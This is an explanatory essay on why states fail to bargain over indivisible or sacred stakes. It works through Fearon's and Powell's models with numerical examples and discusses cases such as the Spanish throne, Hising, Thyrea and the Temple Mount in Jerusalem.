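# Indivisible and Sacred Stakes as Causes of Bargaining Failure Between States

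## What is bargaining failure, and what makes a stake indivisible or sacred?

Bargaining failure between states occurs when two sides fight, or remain in a damaging deadlock, although some agreement would have left both better off. Political scientists who study it treat war as a destructive way to settle a dispute and ask why the parties did not reach a less destructive settlement. Two of the proposed answers concern the stake, or the thing in dispute. An indivisible stake is one that the parties cannot split without losing most of its value to them. A sacred stake is one that at least one side refuses to trade for any amount of material benefit. Jerusalem and Kashmir are common examples of both, and writers on such conflicts often treat the two ideas as one.

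Most current work on the question starts from *Rationalist Explanations for War*, an article by the political scientist James Fearon (1995). Fearon wanted to know whether war could break out between states that each act as a single rational agent and take the losses from war into account. He therefore set aside two familiar explanations of war, that leaders are irrational and that leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he did not doubt that both matter.

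Bargaining failure is harder to explain than it may seem. Suppose a war ends with a province changing hands. The two governments could have agreed to the same transfer before the war, without losing soldiers or money. Even a winner who considers the war well worth it would have been better off getting the province without fighting. *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, by Powell, draws a parallel with strikes, which economists have long had the same trouble explaining. After a two-month strike, a union and a firm sign a contract that they could have signed at the start, saving two months of wages and output. Powell calls this the "inefficiency puzzle".

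Some standard explanations of war don't explain why states fight instead of reaching a deal. War is possible because no world government exists to stop states from using force, but that doesn't explain why anyone would choose something so destructive. Each side may expect to gain more from fighting than it loses, which explains why it would prefer war to doing nothing, but some deal might still be better than war.

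### The bargaining range

Suppose the province is worth 1 to each side. If they fight, side A wins all of it with probability 0.6 and side B with probability 0.4, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 in the fighting. A's expected value from war is then 0.6 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.5, and B's is 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.3. A therefore prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves A with less than 0.7. Both sides prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war, and this set of settlements is the bargaining range. At a split of 0.6 to 0.4, for example, each side receives the share it could expect to win by fighting and avoids the loss of 0.1.

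In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the two sides' costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so its width is the sum of the costs. A change in military strength shifts the range but doesn't close it. For example, if A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range runs from 0.8 to 1. A weak state should therefore expect a bad deal rather than a war.

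The costs in this formula are relative to the value of the stake. Suppose both sides come to care ten times as much about the province, while a war would take the same lives and money as before. With the province's value still set at 1, each side's cost drops from 0.1 to 0.01, and the bargaining range shrinks to between 0.59 and 0.61. Strong attachment to a stake therefore leaves less room for settlement, even when the stake can be split or sold.

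Fearon needed three assumptions to prove that such a range exists. First, both sides recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Second, neither side likes gambling for its own sake. A side that dislikes risk will accept somewhat less than it expects to get from war to avoid the gamble, which widens the range. Fearon doubted that many leaders have been compulsive gamblers, but named Hitler as a possible exception. Third, the good in dispute can be divided as finely as the parties need.

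### Why states miss it

If a bargaining range nearly always exists, something must keep states from finding a deal inside it or from sticking to one. Fearon's first explanation is private information combined with a reason to misrepresent it. In the province example, B might secretly improve its army and put its own chance of winning at 0.7, while A still puts its own chance at 0.6. A would then hold out for 0.5 of the province and B for 0.6, and no division can meet both demands because they add up to 1.1. B could tell A about the improvements, but A would have reason to doubt the claim because it knows a weak B would say the same thing.

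Private information contributed to bargaining failure before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders and most European observers were almost certain that Russia would win. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even if Japan attacked at once. Japan knew much more about Russian forces in the region than Russia knew about Japan's, and it had a better idea of what its own relatively untested army could do. But nobody in St. Petersburg would have believed Japan if it had simply announced that its army was good, and explaining convincingly how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Russia, sure of its strength, offered no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria, and Japan went to war.

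The second explanation is a commitment problem, in which an agreement that both sides want fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Neither government wanted a war over them. But the Finns believed that Stalin would use the stronger position the islands gave him to press for more, and nothing he could sign would have stopped him. They refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. Fearon says only that this fear may have led or contributed to the war. From the outside, such a case can look like a dispute over indivisible territory, although the islands would have been easy to hand over.

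Indivisible stakes are the third explanation for bargaining failure. Fearon's example is the Spanish throne, the immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Spain could have only one king. If A and B each back a candidate, A gets either the whole stake (1) or none of it (0), and neither outcome falls between 0.5 and 0.7, the range that both sides prefer to war. Whichever side would lose the throne therefore prefers to fight.

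Even then, the two sides will fight only if the costs of war are fairly low relative to the value of the prize. If B's cost of war were 0.5 instead of 0.1, B would expect −0.1 from fighting and would do better to let A's candidate have the crown. An indivisible stake causes bargaining to fail only when the bargaining range is too narrow to include an outcome in which one side gets the whole prize.

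Fearon thought indivisibility the least convincing of his three explanations, because states have ways to create a compromise even when they can't divide the good itself. The most obvious is a side payment, which is compensation in money, land, trade or security for giving up the disputed good. If A's candidate takes the throne and A pays B something worth between 0.3 and 0.5, A keeps more than the 0.5 it expected from war and B gets more than the 0.3 it expected. Rulers have often bought and sold territory. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. States can also add money to a transfer of land. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024) mentions that Carthage avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia plus 1,200 talents.

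Rivals can also take turns or draw lots. According to Fearon, Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. In the Spanish case, doubtless nobody thought of alternating the two kings year by year, and a government that tried it would have broken too many conventions for the scheme to work at home. Fearon concluded that the obstacle in such cases is usually domestic politics or a similar cause, and seldom the good itself. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and classed the whole third explanation as a commitment problem, since a lottery with the same odds as the war would always be less destructive if the loser could be trusted to accept the result.

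### What "sacred" adds

Nearly all of these remedies depend on the parties accepting something else in exchange for the stake, and a stake is sacred when one of them won't.

The usual definition of a sacred value comes from psychology. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define it as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendental significance, so that its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods or trade it for them. This refusal is as much social as mental, because people who put a cash value on a friendship, a child or their loyalty to their country show that they are not much of a friend, parent or citizen. Tetlock and colleagues write that "to compare is to destroy". Sacred values need not be religious, and their examples include racial equality for social democrats and individual autonomy for radical libertarians.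 Communities also differ in what they refuse to trade. Tetlock and colleagues expected free-market libertarians to accept sales of votes or body organs that most other Americans would find indecent.

A sacred value is also more than a strong preference. In work described by Scientific American, researchers asked people about upholding sharia and did not count the value as sacred for those who felt strongly about it but would allow compromise in rare cases. Offering payment to people who do hold a value sacred can make matters worse, as Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) found among Israelis and Palestinians in *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict*.

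In the worked example, an indivisible stake rules out divisions in the middle of the line from 0 to 1, but the states can still use side payments. A sacred stake rules out side payments, though it may still be possible to divide the stake. The two conditions therefore need nearly opposite remedies, and a mediator who confuses them is likely to choose the wrong remedy.

A throne is normally indivisible without being sacred. Dynasties fought over crowns, but before nationalism princes also routinely bought, sold and partitioned lands, and a claimant could be open to compensation.

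A homeland is often sacred but divisible. Its people may regard the idea of selling it as obscene, yet a surveyor can still draw a border through it. The anthropologist Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, argues that scholars have missed this because they lump sacred land together with holy buildings and objects. Unlike a temple, which has clear edges, a sacred homeland is mostly an idea. That idea may bear little resemblance to the territory on a map, and believers can keep it whole while the territory changes shape. One of his examples is Gaza, which Israeli governments from 1972 onward proclaimed eternally united with Israel. Governance nonetheless went to the Palestine Liberation Organization under the agreement of 1993, and in 2005 Israel dismantled its settlements there and moved the remaining settlers out.

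Gaza is decent evidence that a state can give up land it has called eternal. It is weaker evidence about sacred values in the strict sense, because a government's proclamation does not prove that the public would refuse every trade. Israel also withdrew unilaterally in 2005, not in exchange for payment, so the case does not show that money could have bought the withdrawal.

Some stakes seem to be both indivisible and sacred, and holy sites are the clearest candidates. Hassner (2003) argues in *To Halve and to Hold* that sacred sites, unlike other land, are indivisible. His cases include Ayodhya in India, where competing Hindu and Muslim claims led to the destruction of a mosque in 1992, and the hilltop in Jerusalem that Jews revere as the Temple Mount and Muslims as the Haram al-Sharif, where failed negotiations preceded the clashes of 2000. If a party will accept neither half of the site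 nor any payment for giving it up, the two usual ways of reaching a settlement are unavailable.

It is debatable how indivisible a sacred site is. The legal scholar Breger (2021) points out that negotiators could divide control of the Temple Mount by function, with separate arrangements for administration, access, prayer and security. Many Jews and Arabs reject this because they want to answer "Who is sovereign?" with "It's ours!", a demand Breger attributes to emotion and power rather than analytical necessity.

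If the parties really will accept no middle ground, war between them is not a bargaining failure, because there was no agreement to miss. Baliga and Sjöström note that war in that situation is Pareto optimal, meaning that no available alternative would help one side without hurting the other, and they leave the case out of their survey. It is hard to establish whether a given dispute is of this kind, because people may not act in line with what they declare sacred, a caution that Tetlock and colleagues attach to their own definition. Sosis reports that during the first Gulf War, Saudi Arabia reluctantly admitted Jewish American soldiers, who wore dog tags that read "Protestant B", to land that their presence was supposed to defile.

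A reputation for holding something sacred is also useful in a negotiation, even if undeserved. Breger quotes two rabbis who argued in 2010 that Jews should enter the Temple Mount regularly, because otherwise negotiators would have no reason to value it as "sacred and non-negotiable". The rabbis may well have been sincere. But a government privately willing to settle for 0.3 can gain by persuading its opponent that it cannot settle at all. The opponent knows this, so it is in much the same position as the Russian ministers of 1904, who had no easy way to tell a real limit from a bluff.

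## Can an indivisible stake make rational states fight?

Suppose the province in the worked example is indivisible, so one side must get all of it and the other none. As with the Spanish throne, whichever side gets nothing prefers to fight, since A still expects 0.5 from a war and B expects 0.3. This can happen even when both sides judge each other's strength correctly.

Indivisibility is an attractive explanation for long wars because an indivisible stake could in principle keep two well-informed sides fighting. Private information explains such wars badly. Powell quotes a later observation by Fearon that after a few years of an insurgency, each side usually has an accurate idea of the other's capabilities and resolve. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years.

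### Paying or drawing lots

One way to avoid fighting is again a side payment of between 0.3 and 0.5. If A keeps the province and pays B 0.4, A ends up with 0.6 and B with 0.4, as if they had split the province.

The other way to avoid war is to draw lots. If A has a 60% chance of winning the draw, it expects 0.6 and B expects 0.4, and both do better than they would in a war. The same is true of any chance between 50% and 70%. A fair coin gives A an expected 0.5, which is no better than fighting. The draw therefore has to favour the stronger side, and the two sides have to agree roughly on how much stronger it is.

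Besides payments and lotteries, Fearon had a more general reason to doubt that indivisibility causes many wars. Most matters that states negotiate over are complicated, so states can usually find something else to trade. Where such trades look impossible, he blamed domestic politics, particularly the rise of nationalism. He illustrated this by contrasting the Congress of Vienna with the negotiations after the First World War.

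Later writers have mostly agreed. Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, point out that an indivisible stake should lead to war only if the parties have no other resource to offer as compensation, a situation they think is rare. The Game Theory 101 course page *Issue Indivisibility* teaches students to treat indivisibility as an explanation for war in theory but not in practice.

### Who would honour the draw?

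Powell's objection is more fundamental. Fearon accepted that an indivisible stake could in principle leave no settlement that both sides prefer to war, but Powell denies this.

He starts from the idea that a war over an indivisible territory is already a lottery, but a destructive one. In his model, A wins with probability *p*, B wins with probability 1 − *p*, and the fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the territory's value. A therefore expects *p*(1 − *d*) from war and B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). If they draw lots with the same odds instead, they expect *p* and 1 − *p*, which is more for both. A lottery without losses is likewise better for both sides than any other method that gives them the same odds but imposes losses, however complicated that method is. This is true even for states that enjoy risk, since the lottery gives them the same gamble.

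The draw fails because the loser would do better by going to war than by accepting the result. Suppose B loses. The draw was worth 0.4 to B beforehand, but B now holds 0. Its army is as strong as before, so it can still expect 0.3 from a war, and it attacks. If A loses, it attacks too, because it can expect 0.5. Both sides can foresee this, so they have no reason to hold the draw.

Powell compares the problem to arbitration. Two firms in a contract dispute can save the cost of a trial by going to an arbitrator, if each has about the same chance of winning there as in court. But arbitration is of little use if the loser can ignore the ruling and sue anyway. Powell concludes that an indivisible stake is really a commitment problem, and that rational states have two reasons to fight rather than three.

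Powell is right that the draw fails because nobody can enforce it, but the stake's indivisibility still matters. If A and B could divide the province, they could split it 0.6 to 0.4. Each would then hold more than it expects from war, so both would keep to the split even without an enforcer. The commitment problem arises here because an indivisible prize leaves one side with nothing. Powell traces Fearon's three kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power, but in this case the armies don't change at all. Indivisibility and the lack of an enforcer seem to cause the war together, since removing either would allow peace.

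Powell's label is still useful because it directs attention to enforcement. Jackson and Morelli discuss two possible sources of enforcement. An international organisation might enforce an agreement, though its members would need their own reasons to do so. A state might also honour an agreement it would rather break so that others will trust it in its other dealings. In the worked example, the penalty for defying the result of the draw would have to exceed 0.3 for B and 0.5 for A.

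People in a laboratory accept losing a coin flip more often than Powell's reasoning implies. Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, had 198 students compete in pairs for an indivisible prize of 100 francs, worth one dollar. In each round a coin flip could assign the prize, but if either player rejected the result, both had to spend money on a contest. Each player's chance of winning the contest equaled their share of the total spending. In theory each player should spend 25 francs on the contest and come out 25 ahead on average, so a player who loses the flip and cares only about money should always reject the result.

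Between 58% and 78% of losers accepted the result of the flip, depending on the version of the experiment. Acceptance was highest when each player had to pay 5 francs to see the flip. Kimbrough and colleagues suggest that the fee kept out players who did not intend to accept a loss, and that it showed each player that the other was serious. But the fee also discouraged pairs from using the flip. They used it 26% of the time when there was a fee and 71% of the time when it was free, and pairs with the fee avoided the contest least often overall.

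We can infer only a limited amount about states from this. The same two players stayed together for 30 rounds, so a player who accepted a loss could hope to win the next flip and have the other player accept the result. This is closer to taking turns than to a single draw for a province. Kimbrough and colleagues also left the last round out of their analysis because players behaved differently near the end, but a state that gives up a province for good is in something like the last round.

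### Paying in instalments

Side payments can run into a commitment problem too. Suppose A pays B 0.4 all at once and takes the province. B now has the money and an intact army, and it could still gain another 0.3 on average by fighting over the province. A won't pay if it expects B to attack anyway. Jackson and Morelli cite the Munich Agreement of 1938 as a concession that failed in this way, since Hitler went on to invade Czechoslovakia.

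Instalments work better. Suppose the province produces an income every year, and A gives B 40% of it for as long as B keeps the peace. B can always expect 0.4 from peace and 0.3 from war. A keeps 0.6, but if it stops paying, B will attack and A can expect only 0.5. Both sides therefore have a reason to continue, even though nobody enforces the deal. Jackson and Morelli cite a proof by Schwarz and Sonin (2008) that a continuous stream of payments can prevent war if the payments come fast enough that the potential attacker always prefers to wait.

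This fails if holding the province makes A much stronger. Suppose B's chance of winning a later war would fall from 0.4 to 0.1. War would then be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to B, and A could stop paying without fear of attack. B knows this, so it fights now, while it can still expect 0.3. A lump sum at the handover would work better, because B could no longer gain by taking the money and attacking. But A would have to pay at least 0.3 at once. A government that can only pay out of future income cannot make this deal, since B has no reason to believe its promises.

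Instalments can also break down because the payer runs short of money. *A Dynamic Theory of Concessions and War* (Yared 2008) models a paying country that sometimes finds a concession too costly for reasons its rival can't observe. The rival responds to a missed payment by demanding more, and the countries in the model sometimes fight wars as well as threaten them. If missed payments had no consequences, the payer could always claim to be short of money.

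Powell's argument weakens the case for lotteries much more than the case for side payments. After a single draw, the losing side has nothing and so has every reason to fight, while a stream of payments can keep both sides satisfied as long as their relative strength doesn't change too much.

### Stakes that divide badly

Most stakes are easier to divide than a throne. A border can run through a port city or a river valley, but the two parts may together be worth much less than the whole, and that loss can be enough to rule out a split.

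Suppose that a share *x* of the province is worth *x*<sup>*k*</sup> to whoever holds it. Half the province is then worth half as much as the whole if *k* is 1, but only a quarter as much if *k* is 2. A accepts a split only if its share is worth at least 0.5, and B only if its share is worth at least 0.3.

| *k* | Value of half the province | Smallest share A accepts | Smallest share B accepts | Room for a deal |
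|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 30% | 20% of the province |
| 1.2 | 0.44 | 56% | 37% | 7% |
| 1.33 | 0.40 | 59% | 41% | almost none |
| 2 | 0.25 | 71% | 55% | none |

The bargaining range vanishes once *k* exceeds about 1.33. At that point A's 59% is worth 0.5 and B's 41% is worth 0.3, for a total of 0.8, so dividing the province destroys 0.2 of its value, exactly as much as a war would. The range disappears at a fairly modest degree of indivisibility here because war destroys fairly little. If each side lost 0.2 from war instead of 0.1, the range would last until *k* reached about 1.77.

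These figures also give reason to question Fearon's assumption that states don't like gambling. When *k* is 1.33, a side would rather have an even chance of the whole province, worth 0.5 on average, than a certain half, worth 0.4. Fearon thought such preferences were rare, but they may be more common than he supposed. Even a cautious leader could prefer to gamble for a whole strait or capital city simply because half of it would be of little use.

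If the province divides poorly, that rules out only a split. A can still take the whole province and compensate B. Because this keeps the province intact, the payment can still be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5.

### What if the war has no clear winner?

The example assumes that the winner of a war gets everything. Fearon's model also assumes this, since the winner chooses its favourite outcome, and in Powell's basic model the loser ceases to exist. But Jackson and Morelli report that almost 70% of conflicts end in a negotiated settlement and almost none end with the complete elimination of one side.

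If wars often end in stalemate, fighting over an indivisible stake is less attractive. Suppose half of all wars over the province end with a front line through the middle, and the two pieces are then worth nothing to anyone. A's expected value from war falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and B's falls from 0.3 to 0.1. If more than three quarters of wars end this way, B's expected value from war is negative, and B will let A have the province. If the pieces keep most of their value after a stalemate, the two sides could have drawn the same line without a war.

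Negotiated endings also raise a difficulty for Powell's account of the draw. In his account, the loser of a draw fights because it still has an army. A state that negotiates an end to a war also still has an army, so it is unclear why it would accept the loss of the province then if it wouldn't after a draw. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) similarly object that the standard theory of wars caused by shifts in power doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. They model war as a series of battles with chances to settle throughout. In Jackson and Morelli's summary of the result, a settlement that was impossible before the war can become possible after a period of fighting.

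Perhaps the battles exhaust the loser, or damage the prize until it is no longer worth another war. Either would explain why a war can settle an indivisible dispute when drawing lots can't. But anyone who blames a particular war on indivisibility should show that something like this happened.

### Has anyone drawn lots for land?

There seems to be no reliably documented case of states drawing lots for territory. The closest is a story in *Heimskringla*, Snorri Sturluson's collection of sagas about Norwegian rulers. In the story, set in the early eleventh century, the kings of Norway and Sweden throw dice for a district on Hising that had belonged sometimes to Norway and sometimes to Gautland, on the Swedish side. Both kings throw two sixes. The Swedish king then throws two sixes again, but one of the Norwegian king's dice comes up six and the other splits in two, showing a six and a one,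 so he wins with thirteen.

*The Gamble of Norway's King Olaf II for the Island of Hising* (The Historian's Hut, 2020) treats the story as folklore, which seems wise. Even as a story, it doesn't test whether a state would honour the result of a draw when it would rather fight, because the kings had met to confirm a peace they both wanted, and they parted as close friends. The Swedish king probably valued that peace more than a single district.

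Sparta and Argos tried something similar with soldiers in about 546 BC. According to the traditional account, they agreed that 300 men from each side would fight for the disputed land of Thyrea in place of the full armies, which went home. By nightfall only two Argives and one Spartan were alive. The Argives ran home to announce victory, while the Spartan stayed on the battlefield and claimed it too. Neither city would accept that it had lost, so the full armies fought, and Sparta won and kept the land.

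Argos was willing to try again more than a century later. In his *History of the Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides describes a proposed fifty-year truce under which either city could challenge the other to a limited battle for the same land, as long as neither was suffering from war or plague. The Spartans at first thought this "mere folly", but then agreed.

The lack of real lotteries fits Powell's argument, since a draw is pointless if the loser will ignore it. But it would be explained equally well if governments were afraid to tell their citizens that they had staked part of the country on a lottery. States do sometimes submit territorial disputes to arbitrators without knowing who will win, so uncertainty about the result can't be the whole difficulty.

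### When peace costs more than war

The argument so far leaves out the cost of keeping the peace. Two states that share a prize, or leave it with one of them, may have to keep armies ready for decades so that neither seizes it. Most of the formal models Powell surveys also omit this cost, though he mentions work by Slantchev as an exception.

In the worked example, suppose that guarding the province in peacetime would eventually cost A 0.15 and B 0.1, while one war would settle the matter and let the winner disarm. Peace then leaves them 0.75 to share. But A will accept no less than 0.5 and B no less than 0.3, or 0.8 in total. No division, draw or payment can satisfy both sides if they must keep guarding the province afterwards.

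Powell works this out more generally for states that care as much about the future as the present. At least one of them prefers to attack if the share of their resources that war would destroy is smaller than the share they spend on deterring each other plus any advantage from arming for an attack. He illustrates this with a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower about the prospect of a large Soviet nuclear force. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union but feared that doing so indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

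The United States never launched that war, so the letter is evidence only that a president took the argument seriously. Jackson and Morelli suggest that American leaders may have held back because they felt a preventive war was inconsistent with democratic principles, or because their fear of the future was not strong enough to justify one.

Powell counts the cost of deterrence as another kind of commitment problem, presumably because states that could trust each other not to attack wouldn't need armies to deter each other. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, calls it "costly peace" and presents it as a new explanation for war, since peace sometimes leaves both sides worse off on average than war would.

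The argument also applies to divisible stakes, but it matters particularly for those that are easy to split on paper and hard to hold in pieces. If two garrisons share a small hill, each might be able to seize the other's half overnight, so both would have to stay on alert. The cost of guarding the halves then has the same effect as value lost in dividing the hill. If that cost exceeds the cost of a war, the hill is indivisible in practice.

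### When the compensation is worth little

The standard answer to indivisibility is still the side payment, which relies on B valuing what A offers. A can give up at most 0.5 before it would rather fight, and B needs a payment worth at least 0.3 to it. So if B values each unit that A pays at less than 0.6, no payment will work.

B might discount the payment because it doubts that later instalments will arrive, or because A can only offer goods that B has little use for. In the extreme case, B gives the payment no value because it regards the stake as sacred, and an offer may even make B more hostile. B also has a reason to exaggerate its objections to get a better price, so a refusal doesn't prove that B would reject every payment.

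The lottery requires no payment, so in principle it could settle the dispute even if compensation is worthless to B, or to both sides. But Powell's objection then applies in full, because the loser of the lottery has nothing to lose by fighting except the cost of the war.

### What remains of the explanation

An indivisible stake can make rational states fight, but only when compensation also fails. This claim is narrower than the usual one about thrones and holy cities. Fearon's scepticism seems right for most territory, since governments nearly always have something else to offer and can often spread payments over time. Powell explains why a lottery is a poor substitute when they have nothing else to offer. His argument doesn't rule out indivisibility as part of the explanation, because the same two states could have kept to a split of a divisible province without an enforcer.

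The explanation also applies to more than stakes like a throne. A stake that loses much of its value when divided, or is expensive to guard in parts, can rule out a split if the losses from war are small enough. The place to look for such wars is therefore among disputes in which one side has offered serious compensation and the other has refused it. The physical shape of the prize may be a poor guide to which disputes those are.

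## Is indivisibility a property of the thing or a product of politics?

Negotiators can draw a line through almost any territory. So when a government calls one indivisible, the obstacle must be what people believe about the land or what their leaders have promised. Political scientists disagree about which matters more. Some think certain places are indivisible because of what believers think they are, while others think politicians make territory indivisible, by accident or on purpose.

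### Why holy places resist division

Hassner makes the best-known case that holy places differ from other land. Finkelman, Pinto Fdeda and colleagues quote his three conditions in *In Statu Quo*: a sacred place forms a coherent whole, it has clear and inflexible boundaries, and nothing material or spiritual can replace it. All three apply to the Temple Mount, or Haram al-Sharif, a walled platform in Jerusalem's Old City. Jews revere it as the site of their two ancient Temples. Muslims believe that Muhammad ascended to heaven from it, and the Dome of the Rock and the al-Aqsa Mosque stand there today.

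Hassner accepts that some parts of a holy place can be holier than others. But ritual and religious law tie the parts to the centre, so a part separated from it loses its sacred function. For Jews, the centre of the Temple Mount is the Holy of Holies, which only the high priest could enter, and only on the Day of Atonement. An offer of the outer half of the platform would therefore exclude the place that makes Jews want the platform. Many Muslims likewise regard the whole compound as al-Aqsa, including the open ground around the mosque.

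Fixed boundaries mean negotiators can't move the site or shrink it. The Western Wall, where Jews pray, is one of the ancient walls that hold up the Temple Mount platform, so the two holy places touch. A Hebrew legal study, *ההגנה על מקומות קדושים* ("The Protection of Holy Places"), notes that two sides might avoid a conflict if they define a site's boundaries differently. Something like this happened in 1967, after Israel captured the Old City. Nobody knew exactly where the Holy of Holies had stood, so Israel's chief rabbis told Jews to stay off the entire Mount. That probably made it easier for the government to let the Waqf, a Muslim religious trust, keep running the compound day to day. Hassner himself counts Jerusalem in 1967 as a successful compromise.

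Because no other hill can replace the holy place, neither side can be compensated for giving it up. Hassner's definition therefore makes a holy place both indivisible and sacred.

Two other holy places show that people can divide such sites if someone forces them to. Six Christian denominations share the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem, which they believe contains the place of the crucifixion and the tomb of Jesus. Each controls particular parts of the building, and a schedule governs masses, repairs and cleaning. In 1862 the Ottoman governor ordered a wooden model of the church to explain the arrangement to his superiors. The model had 200 numbered parts, coloured to show which community each belonged to.

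The Cave of the Patriarchs in Hebron, also known as the Ibrahimi Mosque, is divided between Jews and Muslims. Israel imposed the present arrangement after a Jewish extremist murdered 29 Muslim worshippers there in 1994. Jews use the southern halls and Muslims the northern part, except on twenty days a year, when one side or the other gets the whole building for 24 hours. Before each handover, the departing side removes its carpets, chairs and other objects.

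Hassner argues that peaceful sharing is possible only at small folk sites of little religious importance. The Holy Sepulchre is a serious counterexample, because few places matter more to Christians. But disputes over Christian rights at the holy places helped to start the Crimean War, and Finkelman and colleagues describe the arrangement that followed as temporary, since those who feel cheated by it keep pressing for more. Both buildings have also had an outside power to enforce the rules, which fits Powell's view that the problem is the lack of an enforcer. Two states competing for sovereignty over the Mount would have no such enforcer unless they agreed to create one.

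### What the negotiators could not divide

Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) provisionally agreed on much of a plan to divide Jerusalem. According to *Peace Talks on Jerusalem* (Lehrs, 2013), they held substantive talks about the city in only two brief periods between 1993 and 2013. In the talks of 2000 and 2001, they agreed that Israel would have sovereignty over the Jewish neighbourhoods of East Jerusalem, and a Palestinian state over the Arab ones. The city would contain two capitals with separate municipalities. In the Old City, Israel would get the Jewish Quarter and the Western Wall, and the Palestinians would get the Muslim and Christian Quarters. None of this was binding, because both sides treated each point as provisional until they had agreed on all of them.

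Israeli and Palestinian negotiators agreed that the Palestinians would administer the Temple Mount and that nobody would excavate there. But they couldn't agree on who would be sovereign, which Lehrs identifies as the main obstacle at the Camp David summit of July 2000. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, a conservative Israeli think tank, objects that wide gaps remained on every other major issue. If so, the summit might have failed even without the dispute over the Mount.

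Religion does not obviously require a national sovereign over a holy place. The Shalom Hartman Institute's *Keeping God on the Temple Mount* argues nearly the opposite, that the holier a space is, the less human beings can claim to rule it. Some proposals at Camp David used the same idea. One would have given sovereignty to God and divided management between the two parties, and another would have suspended sovereignty indefinitely. Breger adds that the idea of all-or-nothing sovereignty doesn't fit earlier history, since the Holy Roman Empire contained innumerable overlapping sovereignties.

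In 2008 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, proposed postponing the question of sovereignty over the holy sites and having Israel, the Palestinian state, the United States, Jordan and Saudi Arabia jointly administer them as trustees. The Palestinian leader, Mahmoud Abbas, reportedly agreed with the principle but neither accepted nor rejected the overall proposal. The Palestinians were reluctant to postpone the question of sovereignty.

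This record counts against the idea that holiness alone made the Mount indivisible, because the parties could agree on how to run it. Hassner could reply that sovereignty became so important there only because the place is holy, which would explain why people proposed giving God sovereignty over the Mount but not over any suburb.

### How leaders talk themselves into a corner

The political scientist Stacie Goddard argues in *Indivisible Territory and the Politics of Legitimacy* that the way leaders justify their claims can make territory indivisible. Leaders choose arguments to win support and gain an advantage in negotiations. But those arguments appeal only to some groups, so they also determine who joins a leader's coalition. Some arguments allow each side to see the other's claim as legitimate, while others leave the leader dependent on people who reject the other side's claim, and the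 two sides then enter talks with incompatible claims. In a passage quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009), Goddard calls indivisibility "a contingent outcome", meaning that it could have turned out otherwise.

Suppose a government says it needs a ridge to protect a city from shelling. Its rival can offer to keep artillery away from the ridge, and neither side has to deny that the other has a claim. If the government instead says the ridge has always belonged to its people alone, agreeing to divide it amounts to admitting that this was false. Supporters who joined because of that claim then have good reason to leave.

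In Jerusalem this process took decades. Finkelman and colleagues note that nationalist politicians have used the holy places as symbols of the Arab-Jewish conflict since the 1920s. By the time a British royal commission concluded in the 1930s that a unified Palestine was impossible and that "half a loaf is better than no bread", Arab leaders had already insisted on an independent state in the whole country. In 1980 Israel passed a law declaring Jerusalem, "complete and united", its capital.

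By 2000 Prime Minister Ehud Barak depended on partners who would not support a compromise. Ministers representing three coalition parties resigned just before Camp David, leaving him with a minority government, and his foreign minister resigned just after it. Barak's government also wanted the Palestinians to recognise Jewish ties to the Mount, which they refused to do. That dispute fits Goddard's account well because it concerned the legitimacy of a claim, and it would have remained even if the two sides had agreed on how to divide all the land.

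Two months after the summit, Ariel Sharon, then leader of the Israeli opposition, visited the Mount and asserted Israel's sovereignty over it, and riots followed. Burgess (2004), in *The Sacred Site in Civil Space*, treats the visit as part of a longer conflict between the sacred and the civil, and faults both governments and peacemakers for ignoring that conflict.

The sequence of events doesn't prove that rhetoric caused the deadlock. Barak's partners may have had religious objections to dividing Jerusalem long before anyone campaigned on the subject. Goddard's theory better explains change, since a hill can be just as holy in a century when nobody fights over it. It can also explain how the parties in Northern Ireland, another of Goddard's cases, reached a settlement in 1998 even though the land had not changed. Hassner better explains why nationalists looking for a symbol chose the Mount.

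### Toft on Chechnya and the long view

Even if politics makes a territory indivisible, it may be no easier to divide than something indivisible by nature, like the baby King Solomon proposed to cut in half. The political scientist Monica Toft makes this argument in a passage that Sosis quotes. She sees no good reason to treat the two differently unless someone can show that the belief that a territory is indivisible is fairly easy to change.

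Toft adds a second cause of war, the very long view that nationalists and religious believers may take. Nationalists hope their nation will last forever, and believers may expect a reward after death. A long view makes war more attractive because most of the losses come at once, while the winner can benefit from the territory for generations.

Suppose a province yields benefits worth 1 a year, and a war would cost each side 1. A government that discounts the future by 10% a year values the province at about 10, so war costs it a tenth of the stake, as in the worked example. If it discounts by 1% instead, the province is worth about 100 and war costs only a hundredth of the stake. The bargaining range narrows as it does when both sides care ten times as much about the province. Patience alone doesn't close the range, but if the province can be divided in only a few ways, none of them may fall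 within it.

A long time horizon can also help keep the peace, because compensation paid in instalments works only if the recipient cares enough about future payments not to attack now. Toft's argument is therefore strongest when compensation is already ruled out.

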